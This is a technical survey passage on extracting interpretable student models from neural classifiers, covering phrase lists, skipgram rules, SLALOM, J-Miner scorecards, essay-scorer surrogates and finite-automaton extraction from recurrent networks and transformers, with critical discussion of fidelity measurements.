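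They tested the method on Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, on single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), and on WikiMovies. WikiMovies contains questions about films, paired with Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. Its phrases end in a blank, as in "written by ___", and the program returns the name that fills the blank in the highest-ranked match. For comparison, they built lists from gradients, which measure how much a small change to a word's vector would change the output.

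| Test accuracy (%) | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM teacher | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases, counting forget gates | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases, ignoring forget gates | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Accounting for the forget gates adds about five points on Yelp and on WikiMovies but nothing on single sentences, which have fewer later words that could erase earlier information.

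These figures are all accuracies. Murdoch and Szlam write that the WikiMovies list approximates the LSTM with less than 6% error, but that error is the 5.8-point gap between the two models' accuracies, not the rate at which they disagree. The accuracies imply that fidelity is between 81.8% and 91.2% on Yelp and between 63.5% and 88.9% on the Stanford sentences. Accuracy alone is also a weak reason to use the phrase list, because a Naive Bayes model, which just counts how often each word occurs under each label, scored 82.6% on the Stanford sentences without a teacher. The list is worth having only if it shows what the LSTM does, which depends on its fidelity, and nobody measured that.

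### What phrase matching loses

Murdoch and Szlam also give examples of reviews that the LSTM labelled correctly and the phrase list got wrong. The list counts "is a great" as positive, but one critic wrote that a film's premise "is a great subject for a movie" and then complained that Hollywood had squandered it. The positive phrases "witty dialogue" and "happy ending" also appear in complaints, one about how casually a film treats the witty dialogue of a classic and the other about an implausible ending. The list makes the opposite mistake with "mess", a negative word that one enthusiastic critic used for a film he or she also called "gorgeous" and "mind-blowing".

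The LSTM could use the rest of the sentence in each case. The factors for a single occurrence also reflect some of that context, because the gates depend on the hidden state, which depends on the earlier words. The method loses this context when it averages over occurrences. If "is a great" signals praise in nine reviews out of ten, it gets one high positive score, which the program also applies to the tenth. Longer phrases don't fix this, because the part that reverses the meaning may come twenty words later, and critics rarely word it the same way twice.

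*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) presents a later method, contextual decomposition, that also scores interactions between words in an LSTM. It explains one prediction at a time, so it produces scores for a given text but no student model that can be run on new texts.

### Rules that combine phrases

In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) measured fidelity and let one rule combine several phrases. The phrases are skipgrams, sequences of up to four words that can skip up to two words in between, so "no infection" also matches "no signs of infection". A rule can require some skipgrams to be present and others to be absent. They fitted the rules to an LSTM's predictions with PART, an algorithm that takes each rule from a partly grown decision tree.

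Fidelity here is a macro-F1 score that treats the LSTM's predictions as the correct answers and gives each class equal weight, so a student that always outputs the most common label scores badly. On the Stanford sentences, 87 rules reached a fidelity of 80.2% and an accuracy of 71%, compared with the LSTM's accuracy of 84.1%. Anchors, an earlier method, reached a fidelity of 70.3% with ten single-word rules, including "if *the* is present, negative" and "if *a* is present, positive". A reader can easily follow these rules but learns nothing useful from them about how the LSTM judges a film review.

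The researchers also made a set of artificial hospital notes with a known correct rule: a note counts as a case of sepsis if it mentions an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. They trained four LSTMs on these notes and built two kinds of student for each. Rules that checked only which skipgrams were present reached fidelities of 76% to 84%. Rules that also used each skipgram's importance to the LSTM, computed from its gradients and sorted into five levels, reached 98% to nearly 100%. The difference was larger on real discharge notes, where 825 rules of the first kind reached 61.7% and 16 of the second kind reached 97.9%.

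The better rules need gradients from the LSTM, so they can't be applied without running it. Sushil and colleagues measure a word's importance for whichever class the LSTM predicted, so the sign of the importance depends partly on the prediction that the rules are supposed to reproduce. In their example of a note that the LSTM labels as free of sepsis, "hyperglycemia" has a negative importance, while their main rule for sepsis requires its importance to be strongly positive. This dependence probably accounts for some of the gain over the text-only rules, but the study doesn't test how much.

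### Why adding up word scores suits transformers badly

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a slightly simplified transformer cannot compute the sum of fixed word scores. For example, if "perfect" scores 1.5 points, texts containing only that word once, twice and three times should total 1.5, 3 and 4.5. But a transformer's attention weights always add up to 1, so attention returns an average. The average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so all three texts get the same output. The same holds for any number of layers.

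The proof is simplified in that it leaves out the codes for word position, which let a real transformer distinguish a short text from a long one. Leemann and colleagues argue that even with these codes, a network of reasonable size could not undo the averaging for every possible text. They checked this on artificial texts made from ten words, with labels that followed a linear rule. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 failed to learn the rule and gave almost the same output however often "perfect" occurred, while plain fully connected networks learned it fairly well.

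Although this result is about scores, a linear student can still get most labels right, because the label depends only on whether the score is above or below zero. A scorecard that counts each word once, however often it occurs, avoids the contradiction in the proof. But it still gives "perfect" the same points in every text that contains it, whereas in a transformer the word's effect depends on how much attention the other words receive.

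Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each word two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$. The log-odds for a text $t$ are then an average of the values, weighted by importance:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

Suppose "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of 0, and "dull" has a value of −2 and an importance of 2. A text containing only "the" scores 0.5, but "the dull" scores −1.70, because "dull" gets 88% of the weight. When Leemann and colleagues applied SLALOM to a real film review, "the" did get a positive value and a very low importance. They also deleted up to ten random words from each text and predicted the transformer's new output. SLALOM's error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's.

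The most faithful version of SLALOM is fitted around one text at a time, so it is a local explanation and not a student of the whole classifier. It also ignores word order, so "good, not just long" and "not good, just long" get the same score.

### J-Miner: rules over internal variables

A student can start from the teacher's internal representations, which already combine the words. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) extracts logic rules from a transformer's representations, treating a neuron as "on" when its activation exceeds a threshold. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses named variables instead. Its teachers are copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one of six yes-or-no tasks: spam in text messages, sentiment in short posts, formality, sentiment in IMDB film reviews, toxicity, and sarcasm in headlines.

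The names come from the Jacobian lens, a technique introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $U$ to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. Hidden states in earlier layers have a different format, so the lens converts them first:

$$r = U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

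The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change to a hidden state in layer $\ell$ affects the final hidden states at the same position and later ones. Gao and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The highest-scoring words in $r$ are the ones that this hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

The words the lens shows need not be in the text. When researchers asked a model to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version finds only concepts that a single token in the vocabulary can express.

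J-Miner turns the lens's output into a student in four steps:

1. For each text, record the three highest-scoring words at every position in layers 14 to 23, and pool them into one set. Leave out words from the prompt and the names of the labels, such as "spam" and "toxic".
2. Treat each word as a yes-or-no variable, which is on if the word is anywhere in the set. Drop variables that are on in fewer than 3% of texts.
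3. Rank the variables by how differently they behave under the teacher's two answers, and keep the top $K$.
4. Fit a rule to the teacher's answers using only those $K$ variables.

The ranking in step 3 uses the gap

$$\Delta(v) = \big|\,P(v \text{ on} \mid \text{teacher's answer is } 1) - P(v \text{ on} \mid \text{teacher's answer is } 0)\,\big|$$

If "click" is on in 80% of the messages that the teacher labels as spam and 5% of the others, the gap $\Delta$ is 0.75. The best rule using only that variable then has a fidelity of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta = 87.5\%$, counting both classes equally. Ranking variables one by one could in principle select sixteen that all carry the same information, and finding the smallest sufficient set is computationally hard. Gao and colleagues could try every pair, however. The best pairs averaged 82.1% fidelity on new texts, against 81.1% for the two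 top-ranked variables, so ranking loses little fidelity when selecting only two variables.

The rule in step 4 is either a Boolean rule or a linear scorecard. A Boolean rule joins up to five conditions with AND and OR, and each condition can require a variable to be on or off. A scorecard gives variables positive or negative weights. For the post "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the lens shows "amazing" at the word "soooo", which counts towards a positive label, but "bad" and "worse" are also on and outweigh it, so the scorecard labels the post negative. The Boolean rule gives the same label because it requires "bad" and "worse" to be off in a positive post.

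### How well the rules copy the teacher

For comparison, Gao and colleagues built a word-only scorecard in the same way from 16 words that literally occur in the texts. The table gives agreement with the teacher on new texts, in per cent:

| Task | Always the most common answer | 16 words | 1 variable | Boolean rule | 16 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (SMS) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
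| Sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| IMDB reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 76.0 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 58.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 53.6 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 86.0 | 88.8 |

A scorecard with one internal variable copies the teacher better than one with 16 words on every task except sarcasm. Words do nearly as well on spam, because spam messages tend to share a small vocabulary. On toxicity, 16 words are barely better than always giving the most common answer, while 16 variables reach 90.5% fidelity. On sarcasm, even 16 variables achieve only 45% of the possible improvement over always giving the most common answer, compared with 97% on spam. With 64 variables, fidelity on sarcasm rises to 82.8%.

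The pattern held for teachers of other sizes and from other families. Across six models (three from the Qwen family, plus Gemma, Llama and Phi) and four of the tasks, scorecards with 16 variables had fidelities between 77.3% and 95.3%, and beat the 16 words by at least 11.5 points. The advantage was much smaller on three tasks with more than two labels. On HateXplain, a set of posts labelled for hate speech, the variables scored 66.0% and the words 65.3%.

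The comparison with 16 words is fair in that a person has the same number of inputs to read, but it does not show how well the best word-only student could do. Doubling the list to 32 words on the five tasks that had enough common words gave 74.6%, still far below the variables. A linear model over thousands of words might get considerably closer, but Gao and colleagues did not include one. The words also need less computation, since checking for one takes a single string search, while computing an internal variable requires running most of a 0.8-billion-parameter network.

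### Does the student follow the teacher's mistakes?

Gao and colleagues also measured agreement on the 281 of 3,300 test texts that the teachers got wrong. The scorecards over internal variables made the same mistake on 66.2% of these texts. The word-only scorecards did so on 50.9%, about the same as a coin toss. On the texts that the teachers got right, the scorecards over internal variables agreed with them about 90% of the time, so these students are a much less reliable guide to the teachers' mistakes than to their correct answers.

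A control student used the same variables, but its weights were refitted to the true labels instead of the teacher's answers. It still reproduced 179 of the teacher's errors (63.7%), compared with 186 for the original student. So the student repeats the teacher's mistakes mainly because of its inputs. If the teacher misreads a harmless comment and "hate" appears in its hidden states, any sensible set of weights will lead to the label "toxic". The rule explains how the variables add up to an answer, but the mistake happens earlier, when the "hate" variable is activated inside the teacher.

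### Most of the variables are not in the text

When a variable is on, its name usually does not occur in the text. Across the six tasks, only 9.8% of activations were literal matches, and for toxicity 1.5%. Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards twice, once with only the literal activations and once with only the others. Mean fidelity was 63.3% with the literal activations, which is worse than the 16-word scorecard, and 88.6% with the others, almost the same as with all activations.

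Internal variables do much better than words because the teacher computes them from the whole sentence. In the review that calls a film's premise great and then says that Hollywood wasted it, a phrase list matches "is a great". An internal variable such as "bad" can turn on because the teacher has processed the rest of the sentence, including the "but". The student doesn't have to represent that dependency itself, so the scorecard can be very simple.

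Some of this information seems to build up at punctuation marks, where a transformer can collect what came before. When the researchers ignored every position without a letter or digit and left the rule unchanged, fidelity on toxicity fell from 90.5% to 84.7%. Layer 14 provides some evidence that the variables are not just the teacher's final answer under other names. There, the answer that the lens shows at the end of the prompt matches the teacher's final one only 55% to 60% of the time on sentiment, IMDB reviews and toxicity, barely above chance, while rules built from the text positions in the same layer already reach 83% to 89%. But this test cannot rule out that a judgement spread over many positions is a partial form of the answer.

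The variables' names can also mislead. "Amazing" at the word "soooo" probably reflects emphasis more than praise, so someone who reads the scorecard as a list of meanings would misunderstand it. High fidelity doesn't require readable names either. Across four tasks, the Jacobian lens had the most readable names but the lowest mean fidelity of three methods, at 89.9%. The older logit lens, which skips the conversion by $J_\ell$, reached 90.8%, although 40 of its 64 variables were word fragments or words in other scripts. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of unnamed internal features, reached 91.7%.

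Gao and colleagues tested whether the variables are related to the teacher's behaviour by deleting words. For each text, they took the variable that contributed most to the scorecard's total, removed the words where the lens had shown it, and checked whether the teacher's score moved in the direction the scorecard predicted. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words changed the teacher's score from +7.00 to −6.13. Deleting two random words left the label unchanged. On average over the six tasks, the prediction was right for 61% of targeted deletions and 48% of random ones. The 12.5-point difference is statistically reliable on every task, but the scorecard still gets the direction wrong for about two in five targeted deletions. A deletion can also switch several variables at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of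 any one of them.

### Running the rule without the teacher

To let the scorecard run on its own, Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables directly from the text. They kept the scorecard's weights fixed and fed it the predicted variables. In the better of two versions, they also trained the small network to match the teacher's probabilities through an extra output. They removed this output after training, so every final answer still came from the scorecard.

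This combination agreed with the teacher on 93.3% of texts, compared with 88.8% when the same scorecard used the teacher's real variables. However, the predicted variables were not very accurate. Their macro-F1 was 0.655, about four of the 16 were wrong in an average text, and all 16 were right in only 17% of texts. Without the extra training signal, macro-F1 was slightly higher, at 0.686, but agreement with the teacher was slightly lower, at 91.1%.

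The small network's errors in setting variables can make the scorecard agree with the teacher more often, because those errors tend to favour the teacher's answer. Some errors don't affect the label, such as missing a variable worth 1.5 when the scorecard's total is +4. When errors changed the total, they moved it towards the teacher's answer 91% of the time. They corrected a disagreement with the teacher in 8.3% of texts and introduced one in 3.9%, a net gain of 4.4 points. The small network has apparently learned to predict the teacher's answer and tends to switch on variables that support it.

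This is clearest for sarcasm, where the scorecard's fidelity rose from 75.0% with the real variables to 89.3% with the predicted ones, even though the predicted variables were the least accurate of any task (0.363). The variables that are on give reasons that fit the answer but often differ from what was in the teacher's hidden states. The scorecard also contributes little to the fidelity. A network of the same size that predicted the teacher's answer directly, with no variables or scorecard, reached 92.8%, and the difference was not significant on any task. The combination can replace the teacher and is about 25 times smaller, but most of it is still a transformer that people can't interpret.

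### Copying an essay scorer from features of the text

A student that works without the teacher's hidden states can use measurements of the whole text, such as average sentence length, as well as single words and phrases. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, did this for transformers that grade school essays. They had about 12,700 essays for each of three writing tasks in grades 6 and 8. For each task, they trained one DeBERTa model to score Expression and another to score Conventions, which covers grammar and mechanics. These six teachers agreed well with human graders, scoring between 0.78 and 0.89 on a measure of agreement for ordered grades, where 1 is perfect.

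They described every essay with 61 features, including vocabulary, sentence structure, readability, punctuation problems and the overlap in wording between neighbouring sentences. They then tried four students that predicted the teacher's score from these features:

| Student | Fidelity ($R^2$) over the six teachers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model over six groups of features chosen by hand | 0.33–0.57 | the essays used to fit it |
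| Linear model over automatically formed clusters | 0.26–0.55 | the essays used to fit it |
| Linear model over statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 | the essays used to fit it |
| Random forest over all 61 features | 0.81–0.95 | new essays |

The forest had the highest fidelity for every teacher, even though its test was harder. Only the linear models could be worked through by hand, and they missed much of what the teachers did. Part of the difference may come from interactions between features and part from averaging many features into a few groups. The study cannot separate these explanations.

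The forest has 100 trees, each up to 10 tests deep, so it can have as many as 102,400 leaves, too many for anyone to inspect. Tree regularization addresses this problem by training the teacher so that a small tree can copy it. Hemenway and Wolfe instead summarised the forest with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features. These values describe the forest, which only approximates DeBERTa, so they add another step between the reader and the teacher.

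An $R^2$ between 0.81 and 0.95 leaves 5% to 19% of the variance in the teacher's scores unexplained. Because variance is in squared units, the forest's typical error is a larger share of the standard deviation of the teacher's scores, 44% at an $R^2$ of 0.81 and 22% at 0.95. The unexplained variance may depend on qualities of an essay that none of the 61 features measure, or on combinations of features that the forest failed to learn. It is also an average over essays, so a few unusual essays on which the forest is badly wrong may account for most of it.

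The part that the forest does explain also needs interpretation. The most important feature for all six teachers was "cohesion strength", which combines the overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Another prominent feature, "response completeness", rises with the number of sentences up to five, so both depend partly on length. In ordinary school essays, length, vocabulary and good structure tend to go together, so a forest can predict the teacher's score from length even if the teacher's score depends on something else that good long essays share. In that case, the forest and the teacher would disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, such as a long, repetitive essay with no argument. A test on new pupil essays from the same tasks would not reveal this.

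The Conventions models show how much the conclusions depend on the choice of features. Features that Hemenway and Wolfe linked to the grading guide for Conventions made up only 12% to 18% of the total importance of the top 15 features, compared with 90% to 95% for Expression. The teachers may be grading grammar by how developed an essay looks, but the low share could also result from crude grammar features. The check for grammatical errors covered only certain cases of subject–verb agreement. If DeBERTa detects errors that these features miss, the forest has to predict their effect from correlated features, so cohesion and length receive the importance instead. One researcher also assigned the features to parts of the guide, and no one checked those decisions independently.

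## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks and transformers

Students distilled from text classifiers combine evidence from across a text and mostly ignore its order. A finite automaton takes order into account, but its current state is its only record of earlier symbols. A recurrent network similarly carries forward a single hidden state, so a finite automaton is a natural student for it.

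For example, an automaton that accepts every binary string without "000" needs four states. Three of them record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s. A 0 moves the automaton to the next state, and a 1 returns it to the first. A third 0 in a row moves it to the fourth state, which rejects the string, and it stays there whatever symbols follow. The fourth state therefore records that "000" occurred, but not where in the string.

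The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages. Most extraction methods start with the same seven, which Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982:

| Tomita language | Accepted strings | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | "10" repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no "000" | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
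| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these may be missing) | 5 |

Researchers know the correct automaton for each of these languages, so they can check whether a wrong answer comes from the extraction or from a network that never learned the language.

### Clustering the hidden states

Wang and colleagues used the older method, which turns each cluster of hidden states into a state of the automaton. The main choice is the number of clusters. With too few, the hidden states for "ends in one 0" and "ends in two 0s" may fall into the same cluster. Another 0 then leads to rejection from some of those hidden states but not others, and the automaton keeps only the more frequent transition. Having too many clusters does little harm, because a standard minimization algorithm afterwards merges any states that accept the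 same continuations.

For each Tomita language, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks and tried every number of clusters from 3 to 15. On average, 75% of these extractions produced a fully correct automaton, with a low of 50% on Tomita 3. Many of the failures came from using too few clusters.

A "correct" automaton here is one that matches the language, even if it doesn't match the network. On Tomita 4, some networks scored 100% on test strings of up to 15 symbols but were right on no more than 1% of strings of 200 symbols. The automata extracted from these networks were right on all of them. Nearly every random string of that length contains "000", which the language forbids, so the networks must have been accepting almost all of them. Since every string is either accepted or rejected, a perfect automaton agrees with the network only when the network is right, so its fidelity on long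 strings was at most 1%.

### The L* algorithm

Clustering requires the number of states to be set in advance. Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm determines the number through two kinds of queries to the teacher. A membership query tests whether the teacher accepts a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the teacher and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string on which the two differ.

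L* records the teacher's answers in a table. Each row stands for a prefix, the beginning of a string, and each column for a suffix that might follow it. The entry is 1 if the teacher accepts the prefix plus the suffix, and 0 otherwise. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state, since no suffix tried so far separates them. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) explains two conditions the table must meet before it defines an automaton. It must be closed, meaning that adding a symbol to a state's prefix always gives the row of an existing state, so every move has a destination. It must also be consistent, meaning that two prefixes with the same row still have matching rows when the same symbol is added to both, so no move has two destinations.

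For a teacher that rejects exactly the strings containing "000", the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The table starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The teacher accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so all the rows are the same. L* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 000. L* adds 0, 00 and 000 to the table as prefixes.
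3. The prefixes 0 and 00 have the same row, but after another 0 the teacher accepts 00 and rejects 000. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds the suffix 0 as a column, which separates the two.
4. The empty prefix and 0 still have the same row. After another 0 they become 0 and 00, whose rows now differ, so L* adds the suffix 00.
5. The table is now closed and consistent. L* proposes an automaton with four states, and the second equivalence query finds no counterexample.

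The finished table has four different rows:

| Prefix | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added | What the state records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ends in no 0s |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ends in one 0 |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ends in two 0s |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | has contained "000" |

The moves come from prefixes one symbol longer. For instance, 001 has the row 1, 1, 1, so a 1 leads from "ends in two 0s" back to the start. The whole run takes 19 membership queries and two equivalence queries. In general, L*'s running time grows only polynomially with the number of states. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, so being able to choose the queries makes the problem much easier.

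### Replacing the equivalence query

When a neural network is the teacher, answering a membership query only requires running the network on a string. An equivalence query is harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Testing random strings can approximate it, but if the network and the automaton are nearly alike, it may take a very long time to find a string on which they differ.

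Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, search for differences with the help of the hidden states. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region that covers everything. The search then works outwards from the empty string and tracks the region that the network is in alongside the state that the proposed automaton is in. It can run into two kinds of conflict:

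- The network accepts a string that the automaton rejects, or the reverse. That string is a counterexample, and L* continues from there.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. L* never proposes redundant states, so some suffix must separate these two. The method adds that suffix to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network and the automaton disagree on either string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the network really does treat the two strings differently, so the region is too coarse, and a support vector machine (a standard classifier) splits it.

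Each split adds one region. An older method divided every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals, which would give $2^{100}$ regions for 100 hidden units with two intervals each.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, so each state of the final automaton exists because the network treats some strings differently. Approval of an automaton is much weaker evidence that it matches the network. In the example above, with only one region, the search would end after the strings 0 and 1, since both lead back to that region, and would approve the automaton that accepts every string. To avoid this, Weiss and colleagues give L* all strings of length three at the start and split the first region that causes a conflict into many parts at once.

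For some networks, the process takes a long time and produces automata with more than 30,000 states. Weiss and colleagues therefore set a limit on time or size and keep the last automaton that L* proposed. They found that these automata still matched their networks well. The method also revealed specific strings that networks misclassified despite having scored 100% on both training and test data.

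### State merging, and training past convergence

A third method, from *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022), needs no equivalence queries. It starts with a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix in a sample of strings. The tree reproduces the network's answers on the sample but cannot accept any other string. The method then merges two states if the network gives both prefixes the same answer and their hidden states have a cosine similarity above 0.99. Merging creates loops, so the automaton can handle strings of any length.

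With 300 sample strings of length 10, the method recovered the correct automaton for Tomita 1 to 6 in all five runs. On Tomita 7 it found the correct one in three runs out of five and agreed with the network on 99.6% of new strings on average. Clustering did equally well on the first six languages but reached only 57% on Tomita 7. (Merrill and Tsilivis count three states for Tomita 4 because they leave out the state that rejects forever.)

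Merrill and Tsilivis also noticed that extraction gets easier if training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes. Their networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings within one or two passes through the data. For Tomita 6, extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20 passes than after 2. On the first six languages, the merged automaton also tended to shrink as training went on, though it sometimes grew suddenly. They suggest that continued training pulls duplicate hidden states together. This may happen because the weights keep growing, which pushes every hidden unit towards −1 or 1. A network whose units take only those two values has a finite number of hidden states.

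van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, offer another explanation based on how gradient descent works. They trained a recurrent network on parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, using strings of up to 10 symbols. At first, the network developed a separate hidden state for each string, much like a prefix tree. Then, around the time the training error reached zero, hidden states began to merge. If two prefixes call for the same outputs from then on, and the network already handles one of them correctly, moving the other's hidden state closer also improves its prediction. Their equations imply that two hidden states merge only if the correct outputs agree after every continuation in the training data, and only with enough data and small enough initial weights. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged met the condition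 about outputs. Once the number of states was finite, the network worked on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, the longest tested.

Even then, the network had many more states than the two that parity requires, and only minimization reduced them to two. A small extracted automaton can therefore describe what a network computes while leaving out much of how the network stores it.

A network can also have its states built in from the start. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, add $k$ learnable vectors $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to a recurrent network. After each ordinary update $u_t$, the new hidden state is a weighted average of these vectors:

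$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i s_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t \cdot s_j/\tau)}$$

At a low temperature $\tau$, almost all the weight goes to one vector, so the network moves among $k$ fixed states and no clustering is needed. This method requires training a new teacher. The states are also less informative for an LSTM, whose storage vector $c_t$ can hold information outside them.

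### Extracting automata from transformers

If two strings leave a recurrent network in the same hidden state, any continuation produces the same outputs after either string. In a transformer, two strings can end in the same vector and still lead to different outputs later, even with the same continuation, because later positions can attend directly to the earlier symbols.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, get around this by training a recurrent network as an intermediary:

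1. They train a BERT transformer to tell whether a string belongs to a regular language. For each string, they record the vector from which the transformer's final layer computes the answer.
2. They train a recurrent network to give the same answers as the transformer and to finish each string with a hidden state close to the recorded vector. It uses a copy of the transformer's final layer.
3. They run the L* method of Weiss and colleagues on the recurrent network.

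Matching the vectors helps. Without it, the automaton's agreement with the transformer dropped from 0.97 to 0.93 on Tomita 3 and from 0.76 to 0.51 on Tomita 6. The main results were:

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Intermediary's agreement with transformer | Automaton's agreement with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Brackets nested up to 2 deep | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
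| Tomita 3 | 0.922 | 0.900 | 0.973 |
| Tomita 5 | 0.531 | 0.779 | 0.757 |
| Tomita 6 | 0.502 | 0.529 | 0.760 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 0.478 | 0.653 | 0.691 |
| Parity | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.996 |

Where the transformer learned the language perfectly, the automaton did too. The figures of about 0.76 on Tomita 5 and 6 are harder to judge because the table doesn't include a majority-class baseline. Zhang and colleagues compare them with random guessing, since half of their strings belong to the language. But a transformer that has failed to learn a language may classify most strings the same way, which makes the majority-class baseline a fairer comparison.

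The parity row is odd. L* had access only to the intermediary, which agreed with the transformer about half the time, yet the automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings. The automaton must therefore have disagreed with the intermediary, the network it was supposed to copy, on at least 49.7% of strings. Possibly the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, and L* stopped early with a one-state automaton that happened to give that answer too. In that case, 0.996 is the majority-class baseline. The row could also contain a mistake. Either way, it is not good evidence that the method can copy a transformer that has failed to learn parity.

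The automata were large for languages that the transformers did not learn perfectly. Those for Tomita 3 and for divisibility by 3 had around 30 states, although fewer than 10 are enough for any language in the study, and divisibility by 3 needs only three. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers memorize common patterns when they fail to find the short rule. The extra states could also come from the intermediary's errors. L* also keeps adding states as long as it finds counterexamples, so the size of the automaton depends partly on when the search stops.

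Adriaensen and Maene consider the intermediary unnecessary and apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the transformer, using the vector just before its output layer as the hidden state. They extract Moore machines, which are finite automata that can give each state any label, not just "accept" or "reject". They trained single-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols. On six simple languages, the method recovered the correct machine in 17 of 18 runs.

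As with the recurrent networks, an extracted machine could be correct and still differ from its teacher. On one task, tracking a walker on a row of three squares, the transformers were right 95% of the time at the end of 100-symbol strings. The extracted machines were exactly correct, so they agreed with the transformers 95% of the time. On parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and the extracted machines matched them on only 49.6% of the final positions, no better than chance. This makes the 0.996 in the study by Zhang and colleagues seem even stranger.

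### Weighted automata for natural language

These languages have only a few symbols, while a natural-language task has thousands of words. L* needs a row for every state followed by every symbol, so an automaton with 40 states and a vocabulary of 20,317 words would require more than 800,000 rows, each with several queries. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, therefore went back to clustering, with weighted automata as the students. (An n-gram model is a special case, in which the state is simply the last $n-1$ words.)

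Wei and colleagues used two LSTMs as teachers. One sorted news titles into seven topics with 81% accuracy, and the other labelled Wikipedia comments as toxic or not with 90% accuracy. They recorded each LSTM's label probabilities after every word and clustered them into 40 states for the titles and 20 for the comments. A state therefore means something like "probably sport, possibly politics". Such states are easy to interpret, but they leave out any information in the hidden state that has not yet affected the probabilities. If the LSTM has processed "not" but hasn't reached the word that "not" negates, the automaton's state may be the same as if "not" were missing.

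Each word $\sigma$ has a matrix $E_\sigma$ whose $(i, j)$ entry is the share of times the word took the LSTM from state $i$ to state $j$. To classify a text, the automaton starts with all its weight on the initial state and multiplies by each word's matrix in turn. It then averages the states' label probabilities, using the final weights.

The trouble is that most words are rare. The news titles contain 205,927 words in total. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common word occurs in proportion to $1/i$. With $N$ words of text and a vocabulary of $m$, the median word then occurs about

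$$\frac{2N}{m \ln m} = \frac{2 \times 205{,}927}{20{,}317 \times 9.92} \approx 2$$

times. A word that occurs twice can fill at most two of the 40 rows of its matrix. For the other 38 states, nobody has observed what the LSTM does when it reads that word.

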